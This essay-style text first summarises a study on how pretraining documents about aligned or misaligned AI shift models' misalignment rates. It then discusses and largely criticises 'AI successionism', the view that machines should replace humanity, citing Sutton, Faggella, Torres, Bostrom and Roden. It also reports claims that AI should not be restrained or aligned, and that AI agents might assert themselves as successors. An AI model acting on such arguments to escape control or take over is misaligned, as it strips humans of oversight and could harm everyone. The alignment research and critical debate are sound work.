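The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 percent, which is roughly chance, since a model guessing between the two available actions would be misaligned half the time. This increase also disappeared in the held-out scenarios. The good examples lowered the rate to 9 percent, a drop far too large to explain by guessing, and the improvement carried over to new situations.

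Companies train their models further before release, so Tice and colleagues gave all four the same additional training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

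The experiment asked models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world. A model might pick the aligned answer but behave badly when given tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. In a separate test, the extra documents didn't prevent a known problem in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes misaligned more broadly.

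The main results don't isolate the effect of fiction either, because the documents mixed stories with papers and news. The filter removed serious discussion of AI as well as stories about AI villains. So these figures don't show that *The Terminator* has made real AI systems more dangerous. They do suggest that developers would gain more by adding accounts of AI systems behaving well than by filtering out the frightening ones. Some people already write fiction for this purpose. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI from a group called Hyperstition in some of their experiments.

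## Whether it would be bad for machines to succeed humanity

*Succession* means that machines replace humanity as the beings that shape the future. Some people who expect this look forward to it, and many of them accept that humanity might die out, though people could in principle live on under the machines. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls those who welcome succession "AI successionists". They see AI as humanity's rightful heir, so they think it would be wrong to restrain the machines or even to align them with human values.

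### What successionists believe

Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent machines to seek their own fortunes like grown children, while people, their aged parents, would "silently fade away". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing brains clever enough to make minds that don't need genes.

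Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He argued in four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
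4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AI systems or people augmented by AI. The fourth step is the weakest, because how much power a system gains depends partly on how much access people give it. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, just as most people think death is bad even though it is inevitable.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession by machines. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, marked by the appearance of stars, then planets, then life, and now designed things. Plants and animals are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people could understand a designed mind and therefore change it on purpose. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton says that people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense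 of adventure". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying that it would be OK for humanity to be replaced if it really were holding the universe back.

Sutton's account of design doesn't fit today's AI very well, since developers "grow" models, in Pachocki's word, more than they design them. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but still wanted to know what the successors would be like. He said a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

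Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, is more selective. In *Richard Ngo*, he describes a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future beyond humanity. He has said it would need to be conscious and able to keep developing and generating new kinds of experience. His conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026) also covers kinds of succession that people should avoid. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, a view Shapiro once held but no longer does.

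On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the operating system and hands control to it. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) reports that many readers, including Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. Musk didn't say in the post that people should disappear, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer, although it doesn't control what the operating system does next.

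Something like the following argument lies behind most of these views:

1. Value lies in minds, in what they experience, know, achieve and share with others. A mind's species makes no difference to its value.
2. Machines could have as much of what is valuable as people have, or more.
3. So a future with machines and no people could be at least as good as a future with people.
4. So replacing people with machines need not be a loss.

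### Whether species matters

The first premise is attractive. If someone discovered that an old friend came from another planet, the friend's pain would still matter just as much. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page called the opposite attitude "speciesism", by analogy with racism.

But even if species makes no difference to how much a mind matters, it doesn't follow that one mind can make up for the loss of another. A couple whose daughter dies have suffered a loss even if they later have a happier child. Similarly, a world of machines might contain more value than the present one even though the people who died to make room for it lost everything. The step from the third claim to the fourth therefore fails unless "loss" means only a fall in total value.

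Samuel objects that value is always value *to someone*. This counts against Sutton's habit of judging succession from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view and nothing can be good or bad for it. Successionists can fairly answer that conscious machines would be someone too. But if those machines are never built, nobody is deprived of a life, whereas people who are already alive could lose theirs.

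Replacing humanity would add very little value even by the successionists' own standards. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light. If value grew in proportion to the energy that minds used, machines that left the Earth to people and used the rest of the sun's energy could achieve almost as much as machines that replaced humanity. Forethought describes a similar deal, in which present human values would govern the space around the Earth and AI systems would pursue the greatest possible value far away. Someone who cared only about total value would still want machines to take the Earth's share if they made better use of it, but anyone who gave even slight weight to people's own claims would leave it to them.

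*Alignment and succession*, an essay on the website LessWrong, criticises successionists who want to maximise a single quantity, such as some formal measure of intelligence. A reader's comment on the essay defends a milder version of successionism. The reader would happily see an excellent forest replace many poorer ones, though not all of them, because variety is valuable too. The reader adds that replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus would also be succession without maximising anything. The forest comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that people, unlike trees, have views about being replaced.

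The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humanity in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He held that people are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because nothing is important to the universe. In his view, people's values are human values, and in practice "she's a human being" is often reason enough to help someone. Williams imagined wise, fair and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. If some people sided with the aliens, he thought it would be natural to ask them which side they were on.

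Loyalty to one's own side can't justify everything, since racists have appealed to it too. It wouldn't excuse torturing a machine that could suffer. But refusing to be removed is a much more modest demand, and people don't normally have to prove they are better than their replacements to make it.

Moravec and Sutton might reply that the machines *are* on humanity's side, because they are its children. Sutton says that people can choose whether to regard them as offspring. *Why I am not a successionist* gives a good reason to resist the comparison. Chimpanzee-like apes evolved into humans, but it would have been very different if the apes had bred llamas for meat and the llamas had become clever and morally good, painlessly sterilised the apes and taken over the planet. The essay accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain anyway, but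 not merely because the successor would be better.

A sense of kinship with our successors doesn't settle whether it would be bad for them to replace us. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody should be comfortable handing the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants.

### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

The second premise is that machines could have more of what is valuable. They probably couldn't if they had no experiences at all. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological wonders but with no one conscious to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". I. J. Good had put the value of such a world at zero.

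Shapiro cites Max Tegmark's distinction between three kinds of life. Life 1.0, such as a tree, changes its design only through evolution. Life 2.0 can also learn, and Life 3.0 could redesign its own hardware as well. This distinction usefully ranks living things by how much they can change themselves, but a machine that could rebuild itself completely might still feel nothing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes a bleak case in which an AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make paperclips. Consciousness alone wouldn't make this future good. If the AI felt a faint satisfaction with every paperclip, most of what people value would still be missing, and if it felt pain, the result would be worse than an empty galaxy.

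Faggella's requirements rule out the paperclip machine, and some others who are open to succession set a similar condition. In another episode of The Trajectory, Faggella interviews the British cosmologist Martin Rees, whose view the episode's full title sums up as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. A language model has learned from millions of descriptions of human feelings, so it could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any.

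Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious is a strong reason not to replace people with them, but a much weaker reason not to create conscious machines. If machines that felt nothing replaced people, no one would be left to discover the mistake, whereas people who lived alongside such machines would still be there.

### Rights for machines

If machines had experiences, they would have moral claims of their own. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, partly because they might eventually assert themselves as successors anyway.

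On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

Legal scholars share part of his worry. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes a practical reason for treating something as a legal person, which explains why a company can own property and be sued, from a moral reason, which applies to beings that matter for their own sake. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer of a self-driving car could then tell an injured pedestrian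 to sue the car, even though the car owns nothing. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

The argument from responsibility works well against the practical reason for machine rights but not against the moral one. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter just as much even if its manufacturer might misuse its legal status. The law could deal with both problems by forbidding cruelty to machines while keeping makers liable for what their machines do. Animals already have some legal protection against cruelty, which isn't generally thought to give them a right to govern.

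### Who would decide

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, which relies on nobody being able to organise the world's decisions. If succession came about through uncontrolled competition, nobody would ask the public for its consent.

It probably wouldn't get that consent. Torres writes that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligent machines to take over. That is an exaggeration, and Torres cites no survey, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, also describes giving an AI ultimate control over humanity's future as extremely unpopular with the public. He contrasts this with an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of people in the AI safety community support it. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a wide gap between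 that community and the public.

Sutton says that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. He is partly right, but that is a poor reason to take away the influence they still have. He also thinks it presumptuous for anyone to insist that the distant future go their way, but someone who would end humanity's part in that future is at least as presumptuous.

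People have never required everyone's consent for large changes, and the industrial revolution wouldn't have happened if they had. Succession by machines calls for a stricter standard when it couldn't be undone or might kill people, since a majority can't consent to death on behalf of the minority.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician, has criticised successionists for welcoming the end of humanity, and he also worries about Bostrom's recent work on when to build superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. Unlike a patient who accepts that risk for herself, a company that builds superintelligence accepts it for everybody.

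A reader told Häggström that the gamble was worth taking because humanity would otherwise probably die out or fall under a dictatorship within a thousand years. Even if that is true, people have time to work on safer methods. If disaster were certain within the thousand years and equally likely at any point, a fifty-year delay would carry about a 5 percent risk of disaster. The delay could be worthwhile if it removed a larger risk from AI.

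*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionism, the belief that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, appeals to people in the AI industry. Helping to build a technology that might kill everyone creates an uncomfortable tension, and the belief relieves it. Ideas that emphasize human cruelty and stupidity make the belief easier to hold. This doesn't make successionism false, but it does mean that the people who build AI have a conflict of interest when they judge whether it deserves to take over.

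### Becoming posthuman instead

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that it could be good for many present-day people to become posthuman, gaining longer lives, better minds and richer emotions. His argument is about existing people changing rather than machines replacing them, so nobody has to die to make room. He thinks someone who improved gradually could remain the same person, as a child does while growing up.

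Vaccari (2019) holds in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it is a better state to be in, and he questions the argument that it is. One difficulty is that a change could produce a very happy being without benefiting the person who went through it. If the change erased all her memories and attachments, she might reasonably regard the result as a stranger who had replaced her. Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman is therefore stronger for slow changes that people choose and can stop.

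*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the distinction between machines replacing people and people turning themselves into something else matters less than it seems. Torres calls supporters of both "pro-extinctionist" because *Homo sapiens* would disappear either way. By focusing on successionists, writers such as Samuel and Häggström may give readers the impression that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants humanity superseded. Torres mentions Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might help humanity transcend its physical limits.

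Different definitions of "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, machines could kill every living person without causing human extinction, so two people who both promise to prevent extinction could have very different futures in mind.

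Torres says that people might accept the creation of posthumans but want ordinary humans to survive beside them. Torres thinks this is wholly implausible, since posthumans would find humans useless and in the way. The best reply has two parts. First, the end of a species isn't always a harm to its members. The routes differ in what happens to living people:

| Route | What happens to living people | Does *Homo sapiens* end? |
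|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | They lose their lives | Yes |
| Machines rule and people remain | They live, perhaps comfortably, but lose their say | Not necessarily |
| People freely decide to have no children | They live out their lives | Yes |
| Everyone freely becomes posthuman | They live on in a changed form, if they survive the change | Yes |
| Some become posthuman and others don't | Both groups live on, if the posthumans allow it | Not necessarily |

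Torres's own view of extinction supports this reply. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and thinks extinction is bad almost entirely because of the suffering and early deaths that the process causes. By that standard, an extinction in which everybody freely became posthuman would be far less bad than a massacre. People who think the state matters too would object even to a peaceful extinction. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent so much future happiness. But he might not have objected if happy posthumans replaced humanity.

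Second, powerful beings don't always destroy what is useless to them. People pay to keep nature reserves and old buildings, and a spacefaring civilisation would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Torres's "obviously" is therefore too strong. But people have also driven many species to extinction without meaning them any harm, so those who chose to remain human would need better protection than goodwill. Laws made before the posthumans existed might help, if the posthumans still had reasons to obey them.

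### Roden's impasse

All these judgements assume that people can evaluate posthuman lives. Roden doubts that they can do so beforehand but thinks they ought to try. He calls this double bind "the posthuman impasse", and wrote in a 2010 paper that people seem to be obliged "to evaluate the unevaluable". People could *account* for posthumans, by assessing the ethics of helping to create them, or *discount* them, by considering only what technology does to humans and modestly enhanced humans. Discounting is irresponsible because human technology would have caused whatever followed, but accounting may be impossible if posthumans are different enough.

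Roden traces the difficulty to the way people judge lives. Most ethical theories apply to beings that can feel pain, and liberal ones give special weight to *autonomy*, the capacity to form a plan of life and revise it. Roden imagines a swarm of linked processors that has experiences but no single self. Such a being might have no sense of a life that could go better or worse for it, so it might be meaningless to ask whether it was free or happy.

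Roden's way out goes as follows:

1. People have an interest in evaluating the posthumans they might create.
2. They can't discover the morally important facts in advance.
3. Nothing makes posthumans impossible to understand in principle, so people could evaluate them better once some existed.
4. So people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves, where this would help them to understand the result.

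The obvious objection is the *precautionary principle*, which places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that might cause widespread harm. Nobody could show in advance that a disconnection would go well, so the principle seems to forbid one. Roden answers that a version that forbids every uncertain outcome would rule out nearly all decisions about technology, including the decision to give a technology up. A sensible version requires some evidence of harm before restricting anything. But that evidence won't appear until a technology is close to producing posthumans, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the computer industry from the logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Roden concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable precaution.

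Roden's criticism of the strict principle is convincing, but his overall argument proves much less than he wants. People can have an interest in knowing what would happen without having an interest in making it happen. Doctors would like to know how a new virus would spread through a city, but that gives them almost no reason to release one. The duty to evaluate posthumans also depends on the prospect of creating them, so people could meet it by deciding not to create them. Roden can reply that posthumans might arise from research that nobody intended to produce them. That is a good reason to watch new technologies closely, but not to try to create posthumans.

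His answer also takes people only to the point just before disconnection, because he says the evidence for caution will become available when technical change is "poised for disconnection". At that point, people could examine prototypes and decide to stop. They could also learn from partial disconnections and from the go-betweens that Roden imagines.

Creating posthumans is different, because a disconnected being can by definition survive and reproduce without people. If the first posthumans turned out to be cruel or empty, their makers couldn't simply withdraw them as a company withdraws a faulty drug. The makers might not even survive to evaluate the posthumans, which was the reason for creating them.

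Humans couldn't easily tell whether to trust people who became posthuman in order to judge posthuman life. The philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices to becoming a vampire. Every vampire says it's wonderful, but being a vampire may have changed what they care about. A few volunteers who could still change back would be much better witnesses. Roden's argument gives some support to such experiments if they stay small and reversible, but hardly any to a succession that nobody could undo.
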